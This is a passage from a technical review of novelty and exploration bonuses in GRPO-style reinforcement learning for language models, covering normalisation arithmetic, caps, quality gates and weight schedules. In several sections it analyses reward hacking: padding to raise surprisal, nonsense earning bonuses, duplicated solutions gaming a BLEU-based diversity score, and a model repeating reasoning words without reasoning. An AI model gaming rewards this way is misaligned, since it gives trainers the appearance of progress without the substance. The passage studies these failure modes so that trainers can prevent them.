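By contrast, a model can earn the novelty bonus on every prompt. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes hard reasoning tasks as "reward deserts", where a model usually gets little or no useful feedback. With a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, so the bonus is the only reward in those groups.

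Exploration may help most on hard prompts, so trainers can't simply avoid them. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on school word problems and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 92 from 51, 86, 73 and 11. In relative terms, their exploration bonus improved GRPO's accuracy by about 2% on the word problems and by 22% on the hardest version of Countdown, where it rose from 38.7% to 47.4%, averaged over five runs.

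### How normalisation can undo a small weight

GRPO's normalisation preserves the order of the responses in a group, so the condition above still determines which one scores highest. But it changes how strongly training reinforces that response, and can give a tiny bonus as much effect as a correct answer.

Consider four wrong answers with a task reward of 0 each and weighted bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.0224, so the advantages are

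(0.02 − 0.05) / 0.0224 ≈ −1.34, then −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34

The most novel wrong answer therefore gets a stronger push than the +1 that a right answer gets in a half-right group, although its bonus was only 0.08. (Dividing by three instead of four in the standard deviation shrinks all these advantages in proportion.)

Reducing the bonus's weight doesn't help, because GRPO divides the differences between bonuses by their standard deviation. If the trainer cuts the weight to a tenth, both quantities fall to a tenth and the advantages stay the same. The bonus's effect fades only when the standard deviation becomes so small that the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator matters.

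The same bonuses are almost harmless in a mixed group. If the first two answers are right, the total rewards are 1.02, 1.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and the advantages are about +0.98, +1.02, −1.02 and −0.98. The bonuses change each advantage by only a few hundredths. A trainer who checks the bonus weight only on mixed groups could conclude that the bonus is negligible, even though it determines the whole update on the hardest prompts.

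Without a bonus, groups like the first one would have no effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation of the rewards sets the size of a group's GRPO update. The update is largest when half the answers are right. This no longer holds with a bonus, because a group whose rewards hardly differ can produce a full-sized update.

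Two papers from October 2026 describe the same effect for extra rewards in general. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* studies training in which the majority answer stands in for the correct one. When all the responses agree, even small extra rewards produce advantages with a standard deviation of about 1, unless the extra rewards are identical. The paper adds that the responses may all agree on a wrong answer. *CONCUR* gives an example in which seven of eight correct responses have the same extra score and the eighth has a slightly lower one. After standardisation, the eighth gets −2.47, however small the difference is.

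As that example shows, the problem also affects groups in which every answer is right. In these groups the bonus can reinforce padding or a peculiar style, though it can't reinforce a wrong answer over a right one. In *DAPO*'s training runs, the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising. Over such a run, the bonus alone would determine which answers are reinforced in more and more groups, even if its weight stayed constant.

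This amplification does not ruin every run. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines it in a recommendation model whose reward depends on how many people named an item. After normalisation, an item that one person in 40 named can earn the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One training run diverged, with its distance from the reference model (measured as KL divergence) rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally with the same kind of normalisation and a control on length, so the paper treats the calculation as a worst case. Tuyls and colleagues also added their novelty bonus directly to the reward, and their model solved more problems. Normalisation can amplify a bonus in a uniform group, but how much damage this does depends on what the bonus favours.

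### Three ways to stop the amplification

The simplest solution is to drop groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* does this with dynamic sampling, which keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of groups that each have at least one right and one wrong answer. This rule counts correct answers, so it would discard the four wrong answers above whatever their bonuses were. A filter that drops groups with identical total rewards would keep them, because the bonuses make the totals differ. Anyone adding a bonus to existing training code should check which filter the code uses.

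Adding dynamic sampling to *DAPO*'s other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 42% to 50%. But dynamic sampling removes the prompts on which exploration might be most useful. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty, and proposes drawing more samples for harder prompts instead. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts have a 34% chance of including a right answer, and 32 attempts have an 81% chance. The extra samples take more computing time, but they more often give training a correct answer to reinforce. *ExTra* keeps the uniform groups and uses novelty to learn from them, which makes a sound novelty measure more important.

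A second solution is to subtract the mean but not divide by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The four wrong answers then have advantages of −0.03, −0.01, +0.01 and +0.03, while in the half-right group correctness contributes +0.5 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones. The bonus stays as small as the trainer intended, and lowering its weight makes it smaller.

The third solution is to calculate advantages from the task reward alone and add the bonus afterwards. Gao and colleagues do this in a method that they first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE. It measures novelty with random network distillation, applied to each complete response. They rescale the prediction errors in a batch to run from 0 to 0.5, pay the result only to wrong answers, and reduce it as training goes on. The new advantage is

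new advantage = advantage from the task reward + bonus

When the task reward has only two values, normalisation puts the advantages of right and wrong answers in a group at least 2 apart, so a bonus of at most 0.5 can't reverse their order. But the bonus can still make a wrong answer's advantage positive, and training would then make that answer more likely. Gao and colleagues use groups of five, where a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 if only one answer is right, so the maximum bonus brings it to zero. In a group of sixteen with one right answer, a wrong answer starts at about −0.26, and the same bonus would raise it to about +0.24. A bonus weight that works for small groups may therefore be too high for larger ones.

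When every answer in a group is wrong, the advantage consists only of the bonus, which is never negative, so each answer gets some reinforcement or none. Gao and colleagues intend the bonus to work this way, since they think an exploration reward should never penalise a response for being less novel than its neighbours. The method's limit of 0.5 weakens the reinforcement of errors but does not prevent it. Rescaling across the batch also gives the most unfamiliar wrong answers close to the full 0.5, even if the raw prediction errors are almost equal.

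The table compares the treatments for the four wrong answers above. The last row assumes that a trainer adds the same small bonuses after normalisation.

| Treatment | Advantages of the four wrong answers | Advantage of a right answer in a half-right group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | about +1 |
| Drop uniform groups | none, because the group is discarded | about +1 |
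| Subtract the mean only | −0.03, −0.01, +0.01, +0.03 | about +0.5 |
| Add the bonus after normalisation | +0.02, +0.04, +0.06, +0.08 | about +1 |

The arithmetic is a better argument for moving the bonus than the experiments, which offer only weak support for the third solution over ordinary GRPO. On an easier version of Countdown, plain GRPO reached 67.1% accuracy. Gao and colleagues' bonus raised accuracy to 69.4%. Restricting the bonus to wrong answers raised it to 70.7%, and then adding the bonus after normalisation raised it to 71.3%. That last gain is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 2 points.

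### Standardised bonuses

Some methods normalise each reward separately before combining them. *GDPO* (2026) does this because normalising the sum can hide differences between combinations of rewards. It then normalises the combined result again over the whole batch. The weight on an exploration bonus has an effect only if the trainer applies it after standardising the bonus, because standardising cancels any earlier scaling. With a weight of 0.1 applied afterwards, the four wrong answers have advantages of about ±0.13 and ±0.04, before any adjustment over the batch.

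*MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales rewards by their variance so that each contributes equally. This is meant to stop GRPO from optimizing one goal at the expense of the others, which makes sense when a translation has to be both accurate and readable. But an exploration bonus is meant only as an aid, and automatic balancing would give novelty as much influence as correctness.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. A frozen copy of the model compared the stories in each group of eight, and a story's task reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, averaged over several criteria. In one variant, they standardised the RepExp novelty score within each group, multiplied it by 0.1 and added it to the task reward. They subtracted the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the weight kept its effect.

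The weight is still not negligible. Two standardised scores in a group of eight can differ by at most 4, so the bonus can add up to 0.4 to the difference between two stories. On a single criterion, each comparison is worth 1/7, or about 0.14, so novelty can offset two extra losses but not three. Because the scores are standardised, this can happen even when the stories hardly differ in novelty.

The bonus lowered most of the scores. On one writing test, the trained model's win rate against the original fell from 73.9% without the bonus to 60.0% with it, and on another it fell from 69.3% to 48.9%. The score on a third test rose slightly, from 80.9 to 82.2. Motwani and colleagues also trained three models without the bonus while changing the order in which they introduced the judging criteria. Those models' win rates ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% on the first test and from 51.4% to 72.1% on the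 second. The drop on the first test is larger than this variation, but the 48.9% on the second is only just below the range. Motwani and colleagues do not report that the model exploited the bonus, and the bonus may just have diverted training from better writing. In either case, a weight of 0.1 on a standardised bonus needs testing like any other weight.

### Limiting the bonus or lowering its weight

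If novelty counts for too much, a trainer can lower the bonus's weight or change its formula so that the bonus varies less. Chen and colleagues' experiments allow the two approaches to be compared, because they varied both the weight of DQO's determinant bonus and the multiple of the identity matrix that keeps its logarithm within bounds. A smaller multiple penalizes near-duplicates more severely.

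The sharp fall in quality with a tenth of the identity matrix occurred on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, where pass@1 is the reward model's average rating of a single response. The paper gives inconsistent ratings for the full matrix, 5.92 in its comparison of diversity weights and 6.56 in its comparison of identity matrices, but the fall to 3.44 is large from either figure.

The GSM8K results are easier to interpret because pass@1 there is the percentage of correct answers. The third column of the table shows the largest difference that the weighted bonus can create between two responses in a group of four. These figures follow from DQO's formula and do not appear in the paper. For comparison, Chen and colleagues divided the task rewards by an empirical maximum, so the best responses score about 1.

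| Diversity weight | Identity matrix | Largest difference in weighted bonus | distinct-4 | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | not applicable | 0 | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| 1 | full | 0.41 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| 2 | full | 0.81 | 0.54 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
| 5 | full | 2.03 | 0.62 | 77.7 | 93.3 |
| 2 | half | 1.52 | 0.59 | 78.0 | 93.2 |
| 1 | a tenth | 2.01 | 0.79 | 73.3 | 93.9 |
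| 2 | a tenth | 4.02 | 0.88 | 63.5 | 91.3 |

At a weight of 2, scaling the identity matrix down to a tenth reduced pass@1 from 76.7% to 63.5%, but pass@10 only from 92.7% to 91.3%. Pass@10 fell less because a model that has become much less reliable can still find the answer at least once in ten tries. A trainer who tracked only pass@10 might consider this run a success, because its score was still above plain GRPO's 87.9%.

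A high weight did no such harm with the full identity matrix. At a weight of 5, pass@1 was 77.7%, slightly above plain GRPO. The differences among the better runs are probably noise, since a weight of only 0.5 gave a lower score of 74.6%, but accuracy showed no sign of falling as the weight rose. This counts against any general rule that a diversity weight above 1 is too high.

A weight of 5 with the full identity matrix and a weight of 1 with a tenth of that matrix give almost the same largest possible difference in weighted bonus, at 2.03 and 2.01. Yet pass@1 was 77.7% in the first case and 73.3% in the second, so the maximum size of the bonus can't explain the whole result.

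The reward for small deviations may explain the rest. Suppose three responses are identical and the fourth has a similarity of 0.9 to them. With a weight of 5 and the full identity matrix, the fourth receives 0.45 more than each of the others. With a weight of 1 and a tenth of the identity matrix, it receives 0.80 more. Raising that weight to 2 increases the difference to 1.60, which is more than the reward model would normally deduct for a bad answer. Correct solutions to a school problem tend to resemble one another, so a formula that rewards slight deviations this much constantly pushes the policy away from them. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the order of the results.

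Lowering the weight reduces every difference in the bonus by the same factor, whereas a larger identity matrix mainly reduces the bonus available for moving away from near-duplicates. Both changes helped on Dolly. With a tenth of the identity matrix, halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 raised the average rating from 3.44 to 6.04, with a distinct-4 of 0.84. Keeping the weight at 1 and using half the identity matrix gave almost the same distinct-4, 0.83, and a higher rating, 6.72. In this comparison, enlarging the identity matrix preserved more quality than lowering the weight, but the evidence comes from two small models in a single paper, and the ratings came from a reward model.

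That reward model also limits what we can conclude from the GSM8K results, because irrelevant text could have lowered the task reward in all of these runs. The result at a weight of 5 is no evidence that the same weight would be safe if the task reward came from a program that checks only the final answer.

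## Capping the bonus and reducing it during training

DQO's identity matrix limits how much a response can gain by being different, but the limit doesn't depend on the response's task reward. Dai and colleagues developed Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) after their hashed counts failed. CDE ties the limit to the task reward to discourage reward hacking. It also lowers the weight of the bonus as training goes on, to discourage over-exploration.

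### The capped reward

CDE starts from the average surprisal of a response, B, and adds a limited part of it to the task reward, r:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

The scaling factor α converts surprisal into units of reward. With α = 1, each nat of average surprisal adds one point before the cap. The clipping ratio κ sets the cap. With κ = 3, the amount inside the brackets can't exceed a third of the size of the task reward. The weight ω then multiplies the capped amount and is the only one of the three settings that changes during training.

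As an example, suppose two correct answers each receive a task reward of +1 and two wrong ones each receive −1. In each pair, one answer is typical of the policy, with an average surprisal of 0.1 nats, and the other is unusual, with 0.5 nats. If ω and α are 1 and κ is 4, the cap is 0.25.

| Response | Task reward | Surprisal | Bonus after the cap | Total reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
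| Correct, familiar | +1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | +0.92 |
| Correct, unusual | +1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +1.07 |
| Wrong, familiar | −1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −1.07 |
| Wrong, unusual | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.92 |

Correctness still decides which answers training reinforces. Novelty only changes how strongly it does so.

In their experiments with the surprisal bonus, Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1. A response earns the full bonus once its average surprisal reaches 0.33 nats, a perplexity of about 1.4, and higher surprisal adds nothing. This removes most of the extra reward from padding when the policy is still fairly uncertain. In the earlier example, where padding raised a 400-token solution's average surprisal from 0.3 nats to 0.84, the cap cuts the gain in reward from 0.54 to 0.03.

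The cap is less effective once the policy becomes confident. If the same solution averages 0.05 nats, about 43 tokens of padding are enough to reach the cap and add 0.28 to the reward.

### How far the cap protects the task reward

Dai and colleagues write that the cap prevents the bonus from turning a negative reward into a positive one, which is true only if ω/κ is below 1. With κ = 4 and ω = 5, a wrong answer can earn a bonus of 1.25, which raises its total from −1 to +0.25. With their κ of 3, any ω below 3 keeps the total negative.

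The notation can cause the same mistake. κ divides the task reward in the main text but multiplies it in the appendix, where the proof requires κ to be below 1. A trainer who used the value 3 from the table of settings in the appendix's formula would allow bonuses of up to three times the task reward, so a wrong answer could earn a total of +2.

Even a correctly set cap preserves only the sign of the reward, whereas GRPO reinforces a response according to its advantage. When every answer is wrong, normalisation makes some of the advantages positive however small the bonuses are. A wrong answer can also have a positive advantage in a group with a right answer. Suppose one of n responses is right, and one of the wrong ones has a larger weighted bonus than the others, whose bonuses are all equal. That wrong answer has a positive advantage if its bonus exceeds theirs by more than 2/(n − 1). Dai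 and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem, so the threshold was 0.29, just under the 0.33 that their cap allows with ω = 1. If that wrong answer earns the full bonus and the others earn almost none, its advantage is about +0.06. This reinforces it only weakly, but in a group of sixteen the threshold falls to 0.13, so a smaller difference in bonuses is enough.

The cap does prevent nonsense from earning more than an honest attempt on problems that the policy can usually solve. With rewards of +1 and −1, an honest attempt with success probability p has an average task reward of 2p − 1, so writing nonsense instead lowers the task reward by 2p on average. A capped bonus can offset at most ω/κ of reward. With ω = 1 and κ = 3, nonsense can earn more only on problems that the policy solves less than one time in six. Without a cap, random text that averages 11.5 nats would earn more even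 on a problem that the policy always solved.

Many trainers give wrong answers a reward of 0 instead of −1. This makes no difference in plain GRPO, because normalisation turns both scales into the same advantages, but it changes how CDE works. If r is 0, the cap is also 0, so wrong answers get no bonus. The formula then acts as a quality gate, which rewards novelty only in responses that are good enough. This keeps the bonus from rewarding nonsense, but it also means the bonus has no effect on problems where every answer is wrong. The proof in the appendix assumes rewards of +1 and −1, under which wrong answers do get the bonus, so using the formula with rewards of 1 and 0 gives a different method from the one the proof describes.

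A learned reward model complicates the cap further, because the cap depends on the size of r and ignores its sign. If the ratings run from −6 to 6 and κ is 3, the best and worst responses can each earn a bonus of 2, while a response rated 0 can earn nothing. The cap's purpose doesn't justify allowing the worst responses such a large bonus, so a trainer would have to rescale such ratings before using the cap.

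The bonus can also disappear when every response in a group is novel enough to reach the cap. If the task rewards are all +1 or −1, each response then earns the same bonus, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the mean. A larger α can therefore weaken the bonus by bringing more responses to the cap. With α = 10 and κ = 3, a response needs an average surprisal of only 0.03 nats to reach the cap, so almost all responses might earn the same bonus.

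### Confident mistakes and unlikely ones

Theorem 3.1 is the formal basis for the claim that the surprisal bonus discourages confident mistakes most and favours unfamiliar correct answers. It compares the relative changes in probability of equally correct responses. Dai and colleagues consider these changes desirable because a confident mistake suggests overfitting and an unfamiliar correct answer suggests successful exploration.

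The proof considers one idealised update, which raises the expected total reward while charging the policy for moving away from its current probabilities. The new probability of a response o is

π_new(o) = π_old(o) × exp(η × total reward of o) / Z

where η controls the size of the step and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms, the change for each response is η times its total reward, minus log Z, which is the same for all responses to the prompt. Two wrong answers have the same task reward, so the difference between their changes depends only on their bonuses. The more surprising answer has the larger bonus and loses less, unless both have reached the cap, in which case they change by the same factor.

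Saying that training punishes confident errors more is therefore equivalent to saying that it punishes unlikely errors less. Suppose the policy gives a correct answer a probability of 50%, a familiar wrong answer 45% and an unusual wrong answer 5%, with total rewards of 1.10, −0.90 and −0.75 as in the table. With η = 1, one update reduces the familiar error from 45% to 10.7% and the unusual one from 5% to 1.4%. The familiar error keeps 24% of its original probability, and the unusual one keeps 28%. Slightly weaker suppression of the unusual error seems acceptable in exchange for suppressing a common mistake.

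The drawback is greater if the policy has no correct answer to move towards. If the familiar error has a probability of 90% and the unusual one 10%, with the same total rewards as before, the update raises the unusual error to 11.4%, because no other response can gain the probability that the familiar one loses. This is consistent with the appendix, where a response's probability rises whenever its total reward exceeds (log Z)/η, whether or not the answer is correct. The shift may be useful if the unusual response is a failed attempt at a promising method, since later samples might complete it, but not if it is gibberish.

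Among correct responses, too, the theorem shows that the bonus gives the larger increase to the one with higher perplexity, which may be a standard solution with padding. This supports the claim about good exploration only to the extent that surprising correct answers tend to contain new reasoning. The theorem also leaves out GRPO's normalisation and the noise that comes from learning from eight samples.

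### Accuracy and the timing of the bonus

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 256 problems per step. They switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it could not limit strange text. They tested the trained model on MATH, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, and on problems from the easier American Mathematics Competitions of 2023 (AMC23).

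GRPO alone raised average accuracy from 9.2% to 48.2%, and GRPO with the capped surprisal bonus reached 50.6%. The extra 2.4 points came mostly from the competitions, with gains of 4.2 points on AMC23 and 2.5 on each AIME exam, but only 0.4 on MATH, where plain GRPO already scored 87.3%. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version still gives the AIME gain as about three points. In that version, Dai and colleagues put more emphasis on the finding that ordinary training leaves models confident whether or not they are right.

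On AIME 2025, the model trained with the bonus was behind the one trained with plain GRPO early in training, but later overtook it. Someone who judged the bonus by a short trial run might therefore reject it too soon.

The 50.6% comes from a staircase schedule, which keeps ω high and then drops it abruptly, removing the bonus for the rest of the run. Dai and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant weight and with gradual linear and cosine declines.

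| Schedule for ω | Average accuracy | pass@16, AMC23 | pass@16, AIME 2024 | pass@16, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (plain GRPO) | 48.2 | 91.1 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 84.6 | 39.0 | 36.2 |
| Linear decline | 48.7 | 91.9 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Cosine decline | 49.7 | 90.0 | 44.9 | 40.7 |
| Staircase | 50.6 | 89.2 | 48.5 | 40.3 |

With a constant bonus weight, pass@16 was lower on all three competitions than with no bonus, even though exploration should help pass@16 most. Entropy fluctuated more in this run than under the staircase schedule, but the fluctuation apparently did not give the model more correct alternatives.

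Dai and colleagues conclude that the bonus should be strong early on and then stop, and that the gradual declines weaken it too soon. The cosine schedule fits this explanation, since it scored a point higher than the linear one. A cosine curve stays above a straight line in the first half of training and below it in the second, so if the two schedules have the same start and end points, they apply the same total weight and differ only in timing.

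A one-point difference is weak evidence, though. The paper gives one result per schedule and no measure of variation between runs, and each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points of pass@16. The paper's two results tables also report different scores for the same methods. Plain GRPO's pass@16 on AMC23 is 89.1 in one table and 91.1 in the other, which changes whether the staircase run is ahead of it or behind. The difference between a constant weight and the staircase is the most convincing result, because average accuracy, pass@16 and entropy all point the same way. The order of the three declining schedules is much less certain. The paper tests only one staircase against them, so its results also don't provide a rule for when to remove the bonus.

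Other work supports lowering an extra reward over time, but doesn't favor any one schedule. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) varies the weight of a reward for the quality of a model's thinking while it answers questions from retrieved documents. A linear decline did worst there too, with an average loss of 2.35 points in exact-match accuracy, apparently because the extra reward faded too early. A fixed weight was stable but not the best. It beat the linear decline, whereas in CDE the linear decline was slightly ahead. This difference may come from the kind of reward, since a policy that has settled on good answers can keep thinking well, but those answers can't stay improbable under its own predictions.

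A more recent method keeps some exploration until the end. *PEAR* (2026) trains a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and multiplies its exploration term by

ρ(s) = 0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πs/202))

where s is the training step and 202 is the last one. The multiplier starts at 1.0, passes 0.55 halfway and ends at 0.1. A quarter of the way through it is still 0.87, compared with 0.78 on a straight line between the same end points. The run also includes a small penalty on entropy, so the schedule is not the only thing that steadies it.

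The comparison in CDE tests schedules as a remedy for over-exploration, but it does not test the cap. The constant-weight run had the cap and still failed to settle, so a cap is no substitute for reducing the bonus. Dai and colleagues (2025) report no run without a cap, and none with a different κ or α, in the main text or the appendices. They therefore give no experimental evidence for their warning about reward hacking, and their results do not show how much of the 2.4-point gain depends on the cap. A direct test would repeat the staircase run without the cap and compare the text of the answers as well as their accuracy.

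### Capping the advantage instead

A cap on the reward can lose some of its effect in normalisation, as the wrong answer with a positive advantage shows. The alternative is to calculate the advantage first and cap the bonus relative to that. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, did this before CDE, with a bonus for the entropy at each token. In the code they print, the new advantage of a token is

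A + min(α × entropy, |A|/κ)

They set κ to 2 in all their experiments, so the bonus can at most halve a negative advantage and can never make it positive. (The formula in their text also divides the entropy by κ, so the same α gives half as large a bonus below the cap.)

In a uniform group under GRPO, every advantage is zero, so this version sets the cap to zero and normalisation has no bonus to amplify. It also doesn't matter whether wrong answers score 0 or −1, because the advantages are the same in both cases. The drawback is that the policy can't learn from problems it has not yet solved.

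Cheng and colleagues' bonus shrinks as the policy becomes confident, so they use no schedule to reduce it. When the policy samples a token at an uncertain point and the response is correct, the bonus strengthens the update. The token becomes more likely and the entropy at that point falls, so the next bonus there is smaller. They contrast this with earlier work that rewarded a model for using words typical of reasoning. That model learned to repeat the words without reasoning, and the reward did not shrink as it did so.

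Average surprisal also falls as a policy becomes confident, but that did not prevent CDE's constant-weight run from failing. The two bonuses probably differ because a surprisal bonus keeps discouraging whichever response becomes common, while this entropy bonus does not favour rare responses. The entropy bonus makes the policy learn faster from successes at uncertain points. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen base model trained with GRPO, it raised accuracy on all four mathematics benchmarks by between 0.7 and 3.2 points, and raised pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 46.7% to 56.7%. A version of the model specialised in mathematics also improved in accuracy, but its pass@256 on the same test fell from 83.3% to 80.0%.

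CDE has a second form that caps the advantage too. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method with a critic, and the bonus for each token is the disagreement among the critic's output heads. The new advantage is

A + ω × min(|A|/κ, α × disagreement)

with κ = 3, α = 0.5 and a constant ω. In the earlier example of four heads, the disagreement was 0.22, which α reduces to 0.11. With ω = 1, an advantage of +0.6 becomes +0.71, and one of −0.6 becomes −0.49. An advantage of +0.1 can rise only to +0.13, because the cap allows no more than a third of its size.

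Dai and colleagues varied both the number of heads and the share of the data that each head learned from.

| Method | Share of data per head | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | not applicable | 46.5 |
| PPO with the surprisal bonus | not applicable | 47.7 |
| 2 heads | all | 46.6 |
| 4 heads | all | 48.5 |
| 4 heads | half | 48.4 |
| 8 heads | half | 48.1 |
| 16 heads | half | 48.6 |
| 16 heads | all | 48.4 |

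Using four or more heads adds about two points, but these results don't show that the bonus is responsible. The method also replaces the critic's single estimate with the average of all the heads, which is usually less noisy. No run used several heads without the bonus, so averaging could account for some or all of the gain.

Theorem 3.2, which links disagreement to classical counts in a linear setting, doesn't settle the matter either. According to the appendix, the predicted disagreement is proportional to √((1 − ζ)/ζ), where ζ is the share of the data each head receives. This factor is 1 if each head gets half the data, but if each gets all of it, the factor and the predicted bonus are both 0, because identical data lead the linear heads to identical estimates. Yet the models whose heads were trained on all the data did about as well as the others. The heads of a neural network can still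 disagree after training on the same data, for example because they start from different random weights, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

Other researchers treat disagreement between critics as a reason to explore less. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* trains several small critics on separate sets of prompts and withholds the entropy bonus where they disagree strongly, to suppress spurious exploration. It reports gains of more than 6% on Qwen3-4B-Base, which CDE also used. CDE rewards strong disagreement whether it comes from a promising idea or from odd text, and only the cap limits the damage when it comes from odd text.

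*Count Counts* (2025) warns that a bonus spread over everything a model writes invites "aimless exploration", so it keeps only the strongest novelty signals in each response, up to a fixed fraction of the total. It then standardises the bonus, scales it down and adds it to the advantage. Because the filter selects a fraction, it keeps working as the signals weaken during training, whereas a fixed threshold would need retuning. Unlike the cap in CDE, which makes a very strange response worth no more than a moderately unusual one, the filter keeps the extreme signals and discards the moderate ones. If the strongest signals come from nonsense, only the scaling limits the reward the model can get for it.

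## Rewarding novelty only in answers that are good enough

Under CDE's cap, a wrong answer with a task reward of −1 can still earn part of the bonus. A quality gate prevents this by withholding the bonus from answers that aren't good enough. In the simplest version, the trainer adds the bonus only when the final answer is correct, so the model gains nothing by replacing a right answer with an unusual wrong one. Tasks that have no single right answer need another test of whether an answer is good enough.

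### Paying only for correct answers

Hu and colleagues use this kind of gate in DIVER, their training method for mathematical reasoning. A response earns

total reward = r + λ × min(d, 0.65) × r

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and d measures how much the response differs from the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ is 0.1, and they lower it during training. A right answer therefore earns between 1 and 1.065. A wrong one earns 0, however original it is.

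The main version combines two measures of a response's diversity, d. Textual diversity is one minus the response's average BLEU score against the other responses in its group. Equational diversity is the share of the response's formulas that no other response in the group contains, so a response with ten formulas, four of them unique, scores 0.4.

They also prove that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but they added the gate as a further guard against reward hacking, especially on hard problems. To test it, they compared four rules for which answers get the bonus. Giving it only to correct answers worked. When they gave it to all answers, or only to wrong ones, test performance fell sharply and responses became far longer. Adding a length penalty when all answers got the bonus controlled length, but accuracy remained poor.

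The BLEU formula helps explain the long responses. It calculates the share of a response's n-grams that also occur in another response, counting a repeated n-gram only as often as the other response contains it. If a model writes out the same solution twice, the number of matches typically stays the same while the total number of n-grams doubles, so the response looks about half as similar to the others. A length penalty discourages this repetition, but it doesn't stop a short wrong answer from earning a bonus for strange wording.

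When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus only to answers that were good enough, changing its size, λ, hardly affected test scores, and even a relatively large λ lowered them only slightly. Which answers could earn the bonus apparently mattered more than its exact size.

They compared DIVER with three other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was GRPO with a raised upper limit on token updates, which Jin and colleagues also tried. Another, Entropy-RL, restrains the tokens that contribute most to entropy collapse. The third, pass@k training, rewards the success of several attempts together.

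| Method | Average accuracy, six mathematics tests | pass@32, same tests | Average accuracy, three tests outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a higher limit | 40.7 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
| Entropy-RL | 41.8 | 67.7 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k training | 41.5 | 65.7 | 55.3 |
| DIVER | 43.1 | 70.5 | 58.8 |

DIVER also beat GRPO by 1.3 to 1.7 points in mathematics on four other models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

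GRPO with the higher limit produced more varied responses than DIVER by every measure that Hu and colleagues report, so greater variety alone doesn't explain these gains. Textual diversity was 0.81 for GRPO and 0.70 for DIVER, and equational diversity was 0.58 and 0.48. A likely explanation is that more of DIVER's variety was among correct solutions, since wrong ones received no reward for being different.

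Even with the gate, GRPO's normalisation can still amplify the bonus when every answer in a group is correct. Training then compares correct answers only with one another and makes the more conventional ones less likely.

### Comparing correct answers with one another

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* builds that comparison into the bonus itself. The paper trains a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on logic puzzles and tests it on mathematics. Each response gets a novelty score, s, which is the average surprisal of its 100 most surprising tokens under the frozen copy of the model. A correct response then receives

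bonus = 0.1 × clip((s − μ)/σ, −2, 2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s among the correct responses to the same prompt, and "clip" keeps the result between −2 and 2. The bonus therefore ranges from −0.2 to +0.2, at most a fifth of the reward of 1 for an exact solution. (The task reward also includes payments for partly completed boards and correct formatting, so the bonus is a smaller share of the total.)

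A conventional solution can lose up to 0.2 under this rule, but its reward is still higher than a wrong one's. If only one response is correct, it gets no bonus because there is no other correct response to compare it with. If two are correct, one gets +0.1 and the other −0.1, even if they are almost the same.

The paper scores only the 100 most surprising tokens because its responses run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable. Average surprisal over the whole response hardly differs within a group, while the top-100 score varies 10 to 15 times as much. This also makes the score easier to inflate, because 100 unusual tokens, or 0.4% of the response, could determine it. An odd phrase would stop earning a bonus once every correct response contained it, but the bonus would not then train the policy to drop it.

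With the bonus, pass@32 on 100 hard olympiad problems rose from 29% to 36%, while pass@1 rose only from 2.8% to 3.2%. A separate classifier that labelled the model's reasoning steps found that reinforcement learning without the bonus reduced backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08 times per response, while with the bonus it stayed at 0.41. This suggests that at least some of the bonus rewarded a useful habit, since backtracking lets the model abandon a failing approach.

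Backtracking probably accounts for only part of the improvement, though. The model trained with the bonus was the only one to solve sixteen of the problems. In its attempts at these, the patterns of recovery that the paper looked for appeared in 3 of the 24 successes and 8 of the 488 failures. The patterns were much more common in successes, but 21 of the successes didn't contain them.

The bonus also lowered accuracy on two of the four training puzzles. At the checkpoint that did best in mathematics, accuracy on Bridges was 46.0%, compared with 79.5% without the bonus, and accuracy on Undead was 47.0%, compared with 57.0%. The other two puzzles improved, one of them by 13 points. A gate ensures that only correct answers are rewarded for novelty, but the policy may still end up giving fewer correct answers.

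### Setting a threshold for open-ended tasks

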